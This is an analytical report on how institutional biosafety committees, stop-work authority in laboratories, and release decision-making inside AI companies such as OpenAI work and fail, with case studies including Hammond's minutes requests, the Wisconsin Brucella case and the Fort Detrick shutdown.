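| Dormancy | They don't meet, review or refuse anything, although the committee exists on paper | No meetings, or none with a quorum, while researchers were doing work that needed approval |
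| Routine approval | They vote on proposals they have barely examined | Long runs of projects approved as submitted, without questions or changes, whoever proposed them |
| Deference | They approve a proposal because of who is making it | Fewer questions, changes and refusals for prominent PIs than for others proposing similar work |
| Honest agreement | They examine a proposal and find it sound | Specific questions about risk, with changes or refusals when other proposals fall short |

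Dormancy is the easiest failure to detect, but counting meetings isn't enough. James Madison University's committee meets only when someone has submitted a protocol, the written plan for an experiment, and doesn't meet in summer. The University of Florida's *2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) list two meetings in every month from June to December. Florida's committee may meet more often because it has more to review, not because it is more careful. A long gap between meetings is suspicious only if researchers were doing work that needed approval in the meantime.

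Refusals are an unreliable measure too. A biosafety officer may talk a PI out of a bad idea weeks before the committee reviews the project, and the minutes will then show an approval without objections. A committee that requires many changes may only be correcting forms.

Deference is hard to tell apart from honest agreement. If all 12 members of a committee vote for a famous virologist's proposal, the vote looks the same whether they found the plan safe or were unwilling to annoy her. Comparing her treatment with an unknown principal investigator's would help, but it wouldn't settle the question, because committees are supposed to consider experience, and 20 years of careful work with dangerous viruses deserves some credit. Members are deferring if they also give her credit for her prizes and grants.

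### Edward Hammond's request for minutes

The best-known check on whether the committees were working came from Edward Hammond, a campaigner who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored research relevant to biological weapons. In 2004 he faxed 390 IBCs to ask for their minutes, which the NIH Guidelines required institutions to give to the public on request. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), he was looking for information about bioweapons research, not for faults in biosafety. Many universities declined to share their minutes, and some didn't appear to have an active committee.

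Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gave a House of Representatives subcommittee a long list of examples. Utah State University could produce minutes only for its committee's first meeting, an emergency one called after the university received Hammond's request. At that meeting, the committee's leaders gave members a list of at least 48 projects that the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair, a junior professor, wrote that he had personally approved every protocol for the past year.

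AlphaVax, a vaccine company with about $42 million in NIH grants, emailed documents to members of its review committee and then filed memos stating that the committee had met. One memo dates from July 2006, although the company conceded that the committee had not met since May 2003. Researchers there could have had written approval for their work without the committee ever discussing it.

The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal poultry laboratory where, according to Hammond, scientists first tried to revive the major genes of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Hammond asked for the minutes of the committee's review in 2003 and learned there had been none. The committee appears to have first met in March 2006, a few days after he asked again, and its members spent the meeting introducing themselves and discussing what an IBC was for.

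Hammond also obtained NIH's correspondence with the Institute for Genomic Research, later part of the Venter Institute. It had 400 research employees and about 150 active projects, but its committee had met only twice by July 2004, when Hammond complained to NIH. The institute then identified nine projects that it had not properly registered or reviewed, some involving genetic material from the bacteria that cause plague and other serious diseases. It told NIH that another 116 genetic engineering projects didn't need review.

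The committee reviewed the nine projects after the fact, in January 2005, and NIH said in May that it was satisfied. In June NIH appointed one of the scientists responsible for the unreviewed work to its national biosecurity advisory board. When Hammond asked for minutes again in July 2006, the institute had none for any meeting after January 2005, although NIH expected committees to meet at least once a year.

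Hammond was campaigning for stricter oversight and chose striking cases, so they can't show how common inactive committees were. Hammond told Congress that only a relatively small number of committees met regularly and reviewed research, but gave no count. An institution that refused to send minutes may have had an active committee and withheld them out of legal caution. The individual cases are more convincing than the general claim, because many of them rest on what the institutions themselves wrote or failed to produce.

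Some biosafety professionals who spoke to Undark called Hammond "kind of an asshole" and "like a bulldozer", but acknowledged that he had found real problems. David Gillum, then Arizona State's chief safety officer, who later co-wrote the 2026 white paper on giving biosafety staff more authority, said that much of what Hammond argued made sense. He thought many in the field would agree that NIH perhaps shouldn't police research that it conducts itself. Neither statement goes as far as accepting that most committees were failing.

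### Matching minutes with grants

In 2006 Hammond asked every institution with a registered IBC for its last three years of minutes. From the replies, he and Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, identified 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above, leaving out those that seemed to use level 3 only for HIV. They searched three databases for federal grants for work that appeared to need level 3, then checked whether each institution's minutes showed a review of that work.

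Hammond reported that the minutes showed review of every such grant at only 2 of the 100 institutions, but 32 of the 100 had no such grants in the databases. Among the other 68, the minutes showed review of all the grants at 2 institutions (about 3%), at least half but not all at 11, fewer than half at 28, and none at 27 (about 40%).

A missing match doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the work. At 73 of the 100 institutions, the minutes didn't routinely name the organisms, although NIH had told committees to name them, so a committee could have reviewed a project without leaving a record that Hammond and Race could match. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, which was all the Guidelines required, and some of the grants may have been for research on natural pathogens. Committees may also have approved some projects before the three-year period began.

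The sample probably leaves out some of the worst committees, because it includes only institutions that sent minutes. The comparison is good evidence that an outsider usually couldn't confirm that a committee had reviewed dangerous work, but much weaker evidence that the committee hadn't reviewed it.

In *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a talk at Stanford University, Race (2008) drew on four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions. She found serious, continuing failures to follow the Guidelines and called for the system to be improved or replaced immediately. Her conclusion only partly corroborates Hammond's because, although their professional backgrounds differed, they probably used some of the same data.

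### Surveys of the committees

In 2002, 2007 and 2010, a group of researchers sent hundreds of IBCs questionnaires about their practices, according to Undark. Many of the committees that responded weren't training their members, and many used expedited reviews, in which one or a few people approve a project without the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that experiments requiring committee review received it.

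Undark doesn't report how many committees responded, which matters because thirty institutions would be 15% of 200 responses but only 5% of 600. The surveys may have understated the problem, because a dormant committee might have nobody to fill in a questionnaire and institutions have little reason to admit breaking the rules.

An expedited review can still be careful. One expert might examine a simple experiment more closely than a dozen committee members who don't understand it. It is more worrying when an institution has no process for finding experiments, because a committee can't refuse work it never hears about, and a PI could avoid review by not applying.

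### Why colleagues defer

A committee that meets regularly can still defer to a star researcher. Some members will belong to the researcher's own department, where they share equipment and students and compete for the same space. A member who delays a colleague's experiment for three months may soon need a favour from that colleague.

Members who do laboratory research also submit their own protocols. Someone who demands extra containment from a colleague this year may have a protocol reviewed by that colleague next year, so both have an incentive to be lenient. An AI company's internal review group could have the same problem if its members also have models or products to get approved.

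Tenure adds a more serious risk for junior members. Senior professors help decide whether a junior colleague gets a permanent job, and they may include the stars whose work the committee reviews. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) notes that at many institutions, serving on the committee counts towards promotion and tenure. Ambitious junior professors therefore have a good reason to join just when offending senior colleagues would harm their careers most.

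One member's deference to a PI can spread to the whole committee when few members have the relevant expertise. If only two people understand a virus, the others will tend to rely on them, and those two are the most likely to be the PI's collaborators or friends. Conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem. Virginia Tech requires anyone at a meeting who has a conflict to disclose it before an application is discussed, and to leave during the members' final discussion and vote. NIH now proposes to bar members from reviewing a project if they have a direct financial conflict or "any other conflict of interest". It is unclear from the draft whether sharing a department or awaiting a tenure decision would count. If it did, a small university might run out of people qualified to review the work.

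Outsiders have less to fear from the PI. But the members who are supposed to represent the community are often scientists or biosafety experts, according to Undark, and some institutions now hire a company to run the whole committee. By 2022 three such companies together ran more than 1,000 committees. One charged about $6,000 a year and paid the members it recruited about $150 a meeting. These reviewers don't work alongside the PI, but a company known for refusing proposals could lose customers. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, another of the three, replied that its pay didn't depend on what a committee decided, and that careless approvals would damage the reputation its business relied on.

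### A junior professor in charge at Virginia Tech

Zach Adelman, a young insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's biosafety committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH decided that the committee wasn't working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman told Undark that principal investigators had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

He later became chair while seeking tenure. He and the biosafety staff went through protocols of 50 to 100 pages and assigned each to members who knew the subject. If nobody at the university did, he sent it to someone at another institution. At meetings, the committee considered the researcher's experience, training and laboratory space. Assigning protocols this way makes routine approval harder, because a particular person has to read each one and explain it to the others.

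Adelman sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work didn't meet the standard, and some of these conversations became confrontational. He found the job gruelling but became convinced that a committee can be effective with a committed chair and strong support from the university.

The account is Adelman's own, and it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the chair and how much from NIH's intervention. Senior researchers may have accepted his demands partly because they knew NIH had recently found the committee inadequate. Still, the case shows that a junior scientist can refuse senior colleagues while his career depends on their approval. It also suggests that the earlier leniency wasn't only deference to stars, because Adelman said PIs in general had come to expect minimal review.

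### Committees that argue

Some committees do examine proposals. A reporter for Undark observed three meetings in the New York area and found brisk discussion at each. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study using adeno-associated viruses, which scientists often use to carry genes into cells, belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. NYU Langone's committee examined a laboratory's safety procedures for a strain of the Covid-19 virus adapted to infect mice.

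A laboratory at Columbia University wanted to study the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A community member on the review committee asked whether the laboratory's procedures would keep the two viruses from mixing. This member had expertise in clinical research and presumably didn't need the laboratory's goodwill, both of which help when someone has to question a star researcher.

The reporter had asked eight institutions for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. NYU Langone made the reporter travel to a conference room to watch a virtual meeting, alongside a communications officer and someone from the legal office. The committees that let the reporter in are likely to be among the better ones, and their members knew a journalist was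 watching.

One of the four was Rockefeller University. Hammond found that its committee had met once in 2003 and not at all in the previous four years. Its later openness suggests that a dormant committee can recover.

Institutions may be slow to reply even when their committees are active. They worried about harassment of virologists and about revealing commercially valuable ideas or where dangerous pathogens were. Rebecca Moritz, Colorado State University's biosafety director, supported openness within those limits, but said that some institutions would prefer that nobody knew what they were doing.

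Experts disagree about how common weak committees are. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, said that in her experience few institutions had weak programmes, and that they had good reasons not to tolerate a weak committee. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of American biosafety policy, called the system "very uneven", though he thought his own university's committee, on which he had served for 20 years, worked well. Both spoke from experience and gave no count. Most of the evidence of widespread failure dates from 2010 or earlier.

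### What the published minutes show

Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark that the agency didn't routinely audit committees because that wasn't really its role as a funder, and that it worked with institutions on problems as they came up. This can succeed once NIH knows about a problem, as at Virginia Tech, but a committee that has stopped working makes no bad decisions for anyone to report.

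Outsiders can now check on these committees more easily, because institutions have had to post their minutes, with any permitted redactions, since June 2025. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), the agency also publishes each committee's members by name and role, so readers can look up their departments. Boston University, which works under unusually strict city rules, was already posting its minutes voluntarily. By December 2025, NIH was requiring institutions to enter the web address of their minutes in its registration system, according to the minutes of the research company MRIGlobal (2026). In 2007, Hammond named this company, then called Midwest Research Institute, as one without a registered committee.

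The posted minutes include some evidence of active review. Virginia Tech had 19 voting members present at the start of a meeting in October 2025, although its quorum was only five. A quorum that low could let a handful of people approve an experiment, so attendance is worth checking as well as the number of meetings.

Rosalind Franklin University's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a protocol for a new laboratory that came back to the committee after an earlier draft needed revisions and lacked a form. The committee was clearly willing to make this researcher try again, but a scientist setting up a laboratory has little leverage. A better test of deference would be whether the committee also sends back protocols from the university's best-funded principal investigator.

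Required changes can also be fairly trivial. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) records a low-risk plant project approved "with edits". The committee asked the PI to expand the research summary, move a plant species from one part of the form to another, and add information about the possible release of genetically modified rice. Only the last is clearly about safety, so counting the edits would overstate how closely the committee had examined the risks.

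Short lists of minutes should also be read with care. Portland State University's *Meeting Minutes* page links to minutes from July 2026 but also states that no meetings have taken place in 2026. One of these must be out of date or mislabelled. Even if the committee met only once, one meeting may have been enough for its workload.

These examples come from a few institutions, so they can't show how often committees nationwide refuse or defer. A larger study could now compare how committees treat well-funded and ordinary PIs who propose work at the same biosafety level, which was hardly possible when Hammond had to request minutes by fax. The records would be inconsistent, though, because NIH's *IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2025) is optional.

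The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would make a new template compulsory. NIH (2026) presents the minutes as a key part of a system built on transparency and public access. Institutions would have to keep minutes online for at least five years and post reports of incidents and violations, including cases in which a researcher failed to get the committee's approval. NIH would approve each institution's written assurance of compliance for up to four years at a time, but the draft doesn't include routine audits among the agency's duties. Checking would still depend largely on journalists, campaigners and anyone else willing to read the minutes.

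Publicity may also drive some committees to leave NIH's register. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to provide minutes. By the following September, 8 had provided at least some, while 17 had left the register without providing any. A company that registered voluntarily can leave, which isn't an option for a university with NIH grants for recombinant research.

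The draft would also legalise some of the expedited reviews that the earlier surveys counted as violations, because it would let a single member approve lower-risk work, such as the research on well-characterised cell lines that NIH lists. The member would have to notify the committee at once and report the approval in full at the next meeting, for the minutes. That would give the full committee more time for dangerous experiments. But a star researcher with a lower-risk project would then need the consent of only one colleague, and the other members might not discuss it until the work had begun.

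## The power to stop work in laboratories and industry

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approves an experiment as the principal investigator (PI) describes it, and may not meet again for weeks. If the work becomes dangerous before then, someone needs stop-work authority, the power to stop an activity immediately without the consent of whoever runs it.

Several weaker powers resemble the authority to stop work. Suppose a biosafety officer finds a student handling a dangerous culture on an open bench on a Friday afternoon, in a project the committee approved last year. An officer with stop-work authority can make the student put the culture away. An officer who can only recommend a halt has to find an administrator willing to order it, which might not happen until Monday. One who can only report the violation must wait for the committee to act. The power to refuse approval doesn't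 help because the committee has already approved the project.

Many biosafety officers have no explicit power to stop work. Under UMass Dartmouth's *Roles & Responsibilities*, the committee, its chair and a senior administrator can each suspend research, while the officer advises, inspects and reports. George Washington University's *GW Biosafety & Exposure Control Manual* (2024) lets the officer enter any space at any time to check compliance, but its statement of the officer's authority doesn't mention stopping work. Under Colorado State University's biosafety policy, the committee can recommend sanctions against uncooperative people and can itself temporarily suspend dangerous work in defined circumstances.

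### What a rule has to settle

A written rule on stopping work is of little use unless it settles six things:

- who may stop the work, which could be one senior official, the biosafety officer or anyone present;
- what grounds they need;
- what happens immediately, from putting down a pipette to locking the laboratory;
- who may restart the work;
- who pays for the delay and any ruined experiments;
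- what protects the person who stopped it from retaliation.

A star researcher who objects to a stop is likely to dispute the grounds for it, so the wording of the stop-work rule matters. The *Stop Work Standard* (2026) of the Sanford Underground Research Facility, a physics laboratory in a former South Dakota gold mine, covers any "perceived unsafe condition". Someone who stops a job there has therefore followed the rule even if the condition turns out to be safe.

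UMass Boston's *Lab Closure* is much narrower. The director of the EHS office may evacuate and lock a laboratory because of an imminent hazard, such as a likely explosion or a recent release of biological material, but not because of administrative or training deficiencies. This protects researchers from losing their laboratories over paperwork, but poor training can be dangerous well before anything visibly goes wrong, as it was for Sheri Sangji at UCLA.

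### Four university policies

The table compares the University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2015), Virginia Tech's *Environmental Health and Safety Policy* (2001), Syracuse University's *Interim Research Laboratory Safety and Accountability Policy* and Ohio State University's *Biohazard Violation*. Michigan last revised its policy in January 2026 and Virginia Tech in October 2025. The Syracuse policy dates from April 2025. Only the Ohio State document deals specifically with biological hazards.

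| University | Who may stop work | Grounds | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Any member of faculty or staff; the head of EHS; for non-compliance, a department chair or similar authority | Immediate danger, or serious or continued non-compliance | The laboratory's director, the unit's safety committee and EHS |
| Virginia Tech | The head of EHS or someone the head designates | Immediate danger, significant or repeated non-compliance, or a breach of safety regulations | The head of EHS |
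| Syracuse University | EHS alone if there is an immediate threat to life and property; otherwise research leaders or the department chair | A critical violation, a condition that could quickly become one, or a persistent failure to fix lesser problems | EHS, research leaders, the chair and any relevant safety committee, who must all agree |
| Ohio State University | The biosafety officer, in cooperation with the research compliance office and committee chairs | A PI's failure to carry out required corrections | No separate restart procedure; the vice president for research decides appeals |

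Michigan gives the power to stop work to the most people. Anyone, including a student, may suspend their own work, but only faculty and staff may stop someone else's. Biosafety officers are staff, so they can stop dangerous work without asking the head of environment, health and safety (EHS). If people disagree about whether a problem is serious enough to stop work, the head of EHS has the final say. A star researcher can still complain to the dean, but the policy doesn't give the dean the right to reverse the decision.

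At Virginia Tech, the head of Environmental Health and Safety can stop work over repeated non-compliance even if nobody is in immediate danger. The rule therefore covers a professor who ignores the same small problems for years, a case that Eastern's penalties did not handle well. The biosafety officer has this power only if the head delegates it. The policy does not provide for an appeal.

At Syracuse, a PI usually has 30 days to fix an ordinary violation. If the PI doesn't, the laboratory moves up a level of enforcement and research leaders help to draw up a plan, with another 30 days to carry it out. If the problem remains, the research leaders suspend research and keep students out of the laboratory. But the associate dean for research decides whether the second deadline has been met, and may not want to offend a PI with large grants.

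Ohio State's policy names the biosafety officer as one of the officials who can issue a stop order, but only near the end of a long process. The department chair first looks into the complaint and reports within 24 hours in an emergency or within a week otherwise. If that doesn't settle it, the compliance office, the biosafety officer and others investigate, then send the PI a memo listing the corrections. They can issue the order only if the PI fails to comply fully, and they can then also consider withdrawing research funds and locking the PI out. The policy says that people must deal with emergencies immediately but doesn't say who may halt the work, so the order is mainly a penalty for noncompliance rather than an emergency power.

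The policies cover money and retaliation in much less detail. Under Michigan's policy, a unit that ignored established precautions pays any resulting government fines. The policies at Virginia Tech, Syracuse and Ohio State have no rule on who pays for an experiment ruined by a mistaken stop, so the laboratory would probably bear the loss. They also have no specific protection for the person who stops the work. Michigan requires employees to stop dangerous work, which gives them some protection because they can say they had no choice.

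Under Arizona State's simpler rule, the biosafety officer can halt dangerous work without first getting an administrator to agree, and the committee discusses the decision soon afterward.

### International standards and foreign practice

An international standard once came close to Arizona State's rule. *CWA 15793* (2011), a voluntary agreement published by the European standards body CEN, required an organisation's biorisk adviser, whom many institutions call a biosafety officer, to have "delegated authority to stop work" when necessary. The adviser was to report directly to a senior manager and be independent of the people running the research. An accompanying note described the job as normally advisory, since scientists and their managers remain responsible for managing risks. An officer can still have the power to stop an experiment without being responsible for its daily safety.

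The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed this with ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), which also has a clause on the adviser. Sandia National Laboratories' *Biorisk Management Manual* (2024), a template adapted partly from ISO 35001, has the adviser report to top management and lists duties such as checking risks, investigating accidents and training staff. The list doesn't include stopping work, although a laboratory can add duties. A draft ISO document (2024) on the skills advisers need has a similar list. These omissions are only weak evidence that the standard-setters have abandoned the power to stop work, because the 2011 agreement also left it out of its list of duties and granted it in a separate sentence.

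British and Canadian examples focus more on approval and information. London Metropolitan University's *Biological Safety Policy* bars anyone from starting work with genetically modified organisms until a committee has reviewed the risk assessment and the researcher has registered the work with the health and safety team. Like the access to records in Canada's proposed licensing system, this rule helps safety staff find out about dangerous work but doesn't give them the power to stop it.

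### Workplaces where anyone can stop a job

Some US Department of Energy laboratories let people outside the safety staff stop work. Berkeley Lab (2025) gives every employee, contractor and visitor from an outside organisation the right and the responsibility to do so, regardless of experience. On paper, a technician in her first week can stop an eminent physicist's experiment. She asks everyone to stop, warns people nearby and helps make the area safe, then tells her managers and the site's operations centre. The lab promises in its policy that nobody will face retaliation for this.

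Managers of the halted work investigate, and the safety division helps if asked. The managers can't restart the work alone. They must first correct any uncontrolled hazard, settle professional disagreements, brief everyone affected and reach agreement with the safety division. An older manual from Jefferson Lab, another Department of Energy laboratory, required written permission to restart and had the chief operations officer settle disputes.

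Berkeley Lab also distinguishes stopping work from pausing it. If one researcher is uneasy about what another is doing, they can pause the work, talk it over and carry on without involving managers or safety staff. This makes it easy to raise a doubt, but a junior researcher may find it hard to tell a senior one that the explanation isn't convincing, in which case the pause ends because the senior researcher wants it to.

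The policy is less clear about the grounds for a formal stop. Its opening refers to any unsafe condition a worker perceives, but its procedure calls for a stop when there is imminent danger of death, serious injury or major harm to the public or environment. A worker could reasonably wonder whether a lesser hazard justifies a stop.

Offshore drilling shows that people can have the power to stop work and not use it. Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, told its crews that anyone could stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010 the crew tested whether the well was sealed and got readings from which they should have concluded that it wasn't. They and the supervisors from BP, the oil company in charge of the well, accepted a harmless explanation for the readings and carried on. The rig exploded that night, killing 11 people.

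According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, 46% of crew members surveyed a few weeks earlier felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But that question was about reporting, not stopping work. The people who ran the test seem to have been mistaken more than afraid, and a promise of no retaliation can't help people who don't recognise the danger.

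### How often universities use the power

Universities seem to close laboratories for safety reasons very rarely. UCLA's safety director couldn't recall a single closure, and the university that Basbug and colleagues studied had no record of one. These are only two universities, and neither account covers times when an officer quietly asked someone to stop and the person agreed. A university where officers and researchers have good informal relations might rarely need a formal order.

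But safety staff may also hold back when they should act. When senior safety staff disagree about what power they have, as they did at UCLA, an inspector is unlikely to try to stop the work of a professor with a named chair. According to Gillum and Vogel, officers already soften their warnings, and a stop order would strain a working relationship much more than a warning.

Lab members have reasons to stay silent beyond the interruption and embarrassment that Evans and Silbey described. A graduate student needs the PI's recommendation to get a job. A university can forbid the PI to dismiss a student who stops an experiment, but it can hardly make the PI write a strong letter.

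### Unauthorised *Brucella* research at Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin-Madison barred Gary Splitter, a faculty member for nearly 32 years, from laboratory research for five years. He studied *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a long, flu-like illness and that the US government treats as a serious threat to people and animals. Inside Higher Ed called such punishments "extremely rare".

During a routine inspection in August 2007, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned that Splitter's laboratory had made antibiotic-resistant strains without university or government approval. The main worry was that an infected worker would be harder to treat. By January 2008 the university had closed the laboratory, begun an investigation and had the bacteria destroyed, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Wisconsin professor suspended for unauthorized research* (2010).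 The university also paid a $40,000 federal fine. In January 2010 the provost announced the five-year ban, backdated to December 2008, when Splitter lost access to his level 3 laboratory. He could still teach, analyse data and write papers.

Splitter said he knew that a student had made bacteria resistant to the antibiotic spectinomycin, but thought this needed no special approval because doctors don't use that drug to treat the disease. He said he learned only after the inspection that the same gene also protected the bacteria against streptomycin, which doctors do use to treat it. He said a researcher who had since left had made the other strain. He also blamed the university for poor training and for not asking about every genetic change on its forms. The provost replied that his explanation "lacked credibility". Splitter didn't appeal, citing the expense.

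He should have known the approval system well, since he had served on the university's IBC from 2003 to 2006. According to a UW-Madison news summary, he played a key role in reviewing research on the 1918 influenza strain and other dangerous agents.

The CDC's inspectors found the problem, and university administrators closed the laboratory and punished Splitter. The AVMA's account doesn't mention the biosafety officer, so it is unclear whether the officer could have closed the laboratory. Even an officer with full authority to stop work would first have had to learn about the strains, which the laboratory hadn't declared. An inspection that compared the bacteria in the freezer with the approved list might have helped more than a stronger power to stop work.

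The case shows a university can act against a long-serving professor with a strong publication record. But the university acted after federal inspectors had found the violation, when protecting him could have endangered other people's research. William Mellon, an associate dean, said breaking the rules put the "entire program" at risk. It is much harder to say what the university would have done if only its own officer had complained.

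Other problems in the laboratory did not lead to a comparable punishment. At least two of its staff caught brucellosis, and one developed cysts in the brain, according to UW-Madison's *Reports find UW lab oversight weak*. Mellon said one worker's illness didn't come from the unauthorised strain, UW-Madison's *On Campus* reported. Infections can happen in a laboratory that follows every rule, so these cases don't prove that anyone should have closed this one sooner.

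### The shutdown at Fort Detrick

In 2025 the federal government stopped all experimental work at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland. The facility belongs to an NIH institute and had 168 staff. Its researchers study Ebola and other deadly viruses at biosafety level 4.

In March a contractor at a high-security NIH lab poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel, according to a federal health official cited in The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said he didn't hear about it for weeks. Fox News' *HHS halts work high risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* reports that the contractor lost the job and that the health department said there had been another safety incident in November. The department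 put the lab's director, Connie Schmaljohn, on leave. Sharyl Attkisson's *NIH Halts Operations at US Biolab After Shocking Sabotage Incident* (2025), on a commentator's website, attributes this to Schmaljohn's failure to tell her superiors promptly.

NIH halted the work at 5 p.m. on 29 April, 50 days after the date that members of Congress later gave for the incident. A spokesman blamed "personnel issues involving contract staff" that had damaged the safety culture. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab* was sceptical, because the administration was making chaotic cuts across the health department at the time. Both explanations could be partly true. If the sabotage happened as officials described, it was a good reason to stop using the affected equipment immediately, but it doesn't by itself explain why every experiment had to stop seven weeks later.

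The shutdown lasted for months. In a March 2026 letter, three Maryland lawmakers were still asking when it had officially ended, what the FBI had found, whether safety procedures had changed, which projects had ended and what had happened to the research animals (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2026). By then NIH had moved the facility to another division and was reportedly giving less priority to research on pandemics and biological weapons. Without a clear public account of the restart, outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from a change of policy.

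Senior federal officials imposed this halt, and their public statements don't establish whether the facility's biosafety officer could have. An officer with the power to stop work locally might have withdrawn the damaged suits and suspended the contractor's access within hours, while safe experiments continued. If the officer could act only through Schmaljohn, any halt would have depended on the person officials later blamed for the delay. The case provides little evidence about deference to star researchers, because the person who allegedly caused the danger was a contractor.

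### The cost of stopping work by mistake

Stopping work for even a day can ruin an experiment. Cells die, infected animals pass the stage at which a scientist needed to examine them, and a student may have to repeat months of work. If the officer was wrong to stop the work, the researchers may also be slower to ask that officer for advice next time.

Stopping work can be right even when the work would probably have gone well. It is worthwhile on average if the chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do, is greater than the cost of stopping. If a halt would waste $50,000 and an accident would do $5 million of harm, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. At a chance of 2%, 98 out of 100 stops would interrupt work that would have ended safely. If a university treated each of those stops as a blunder, its officers would soon learn not to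 act.

In practice nobody knows *p* very precisely. A PI loses the experiment if work is stopped, while an accident might injure a student, a cleaner or someone outside the university. A PI may therefore sincerely think a stop is unreasonable when it isn't. The university could reduce resentment by paying for materials ruined by a mistaken stop made in good faith, although researchers might then be less careful to avoid one.

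People could also misuse the power to stop work. A researcher might report a false hazard to delay a rival's paper, and an officer might single out a professor who had been rude. The alleged sabotage at Fort Detrick suggests how far a private quarrel in a laboratory can go, although it wasn't a misuse of this power. The risk of misuse is greater where anyone may stop work, though the person whose work is stopped is also more likely to have colleagues present who can contradict a false claim.

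A right to challenge a decision to stop work helps protect researchers from both mistaken and malicious decisions. Under the University of Hawai‘i's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* rules, a researcher can ask the committee to reconsider and can object to a decision-maker who is biased or has a conflict of interest. Michigan requires anyone who stops dangerous work to tell the laboratory's director, the department chair, the safety committee and EHS immediately, so several people can quickly check the reason. Appeals are more dangerous if work may continue while they are pending, because a star researcher could then continue an unsafe experiment by appealing.

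The restart rule largely determines how much harm a mistake does. Syracuse's requirement that everyone agree to a restart makes it harder for a powerful PI to force a laboratory open, but it also lets one overcautious official keep it shut. A deadline for reviewing each stop, with a named person to settle disagreements, would limit the delay without weakening the officer's power to act first. The officer can also limit disruption by stopping as little work as possible. If a safety cabinet is faulty, the laboratory can close the cabinet and still feed its animals, keep its freezers running and finish work that doesn't require the cabinet.

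## Where safety teams sit in AI companies and who decides

AI companies decide for themselves who hears about a dangerous test result and who may act on it. Suppose a safety team finds, a week before a launch, that a new model could help a novice make a known pathogen. If the team can only advise, it can tell the chief executive, who may launch on time anyway. If it can delay the launch until someone finishes another test or answers its questions, someone else then decides whether to launch. If it has a veto, the company can't launch without its agreement.

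The names companies give their safety teams' powers can be misleading. A veto that a superior can override only lets the team delay a launch, and a right to request more tests doesn't cause any delay if the launch can go ahead without them.

### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's release decisions still start from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers readers to the earlier document's appendix on decision-making to find out who approves a release. OpenAI has been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of it dates back to 2023.

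Before a release, staff run the model through standard tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, though it can ask for deeper research first. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report describing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.

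The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

The advisory group decides a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model might lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These decisions can affect a release, because a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before it is released. A chief executive who wanted to release such a model without those safeguards would have to reject the group's advice openly, and OpenAI requires staff to document the group's decision and its reasons.

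But the group can't "filibuster", because the framework lets the leaders decide without its participation. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an advisory group that could block a release by not meeting would have a veto it didn't have to defend. The rule also means that the group's requests for more evidence are only advisory.

The chief executive or a designee also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions needed. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed. Arizona State's biosafety committee also has renewable one-year terms, and in both places an administrator or executive can drop a troublesome member by not reappointing them. Arizona State's members can at least refuse an experiment while they serve.

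The rule requires development to halt at the "Critical" threshold whether or not anyone recommends it, but someone has to determine that the model has reached the threshold and make sure the work stops. If the chief executive ignored the rule, only the board could enforce it from inside the company.

### What OpenAI's board can do

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the leaders' decisions and require reports from them. It has also had authority to delay launches over safety concerns since it became an independent board committee in September 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

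Both powers depend on hearing about a problem in time. The framework gives the committee a right to information from the company's leaders, who may be the people who rejected the advisory group's recommendation. It doesn't give the group a right to take a disagreement directly to the committee. A board may also hesitate to use its power, and OpenAI's directors had reason to hesitate after more than 700 employees threatened to leave in November 2023.

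The Frontier Governance Framework adds a second board. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and an Irish subsidiary for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The subsidiary's directors oversee the most serious risks for European purposes. They have a formal role that the American company's managers can't simply ignore, but they would find it hard to resist a parent company determined to release a model.

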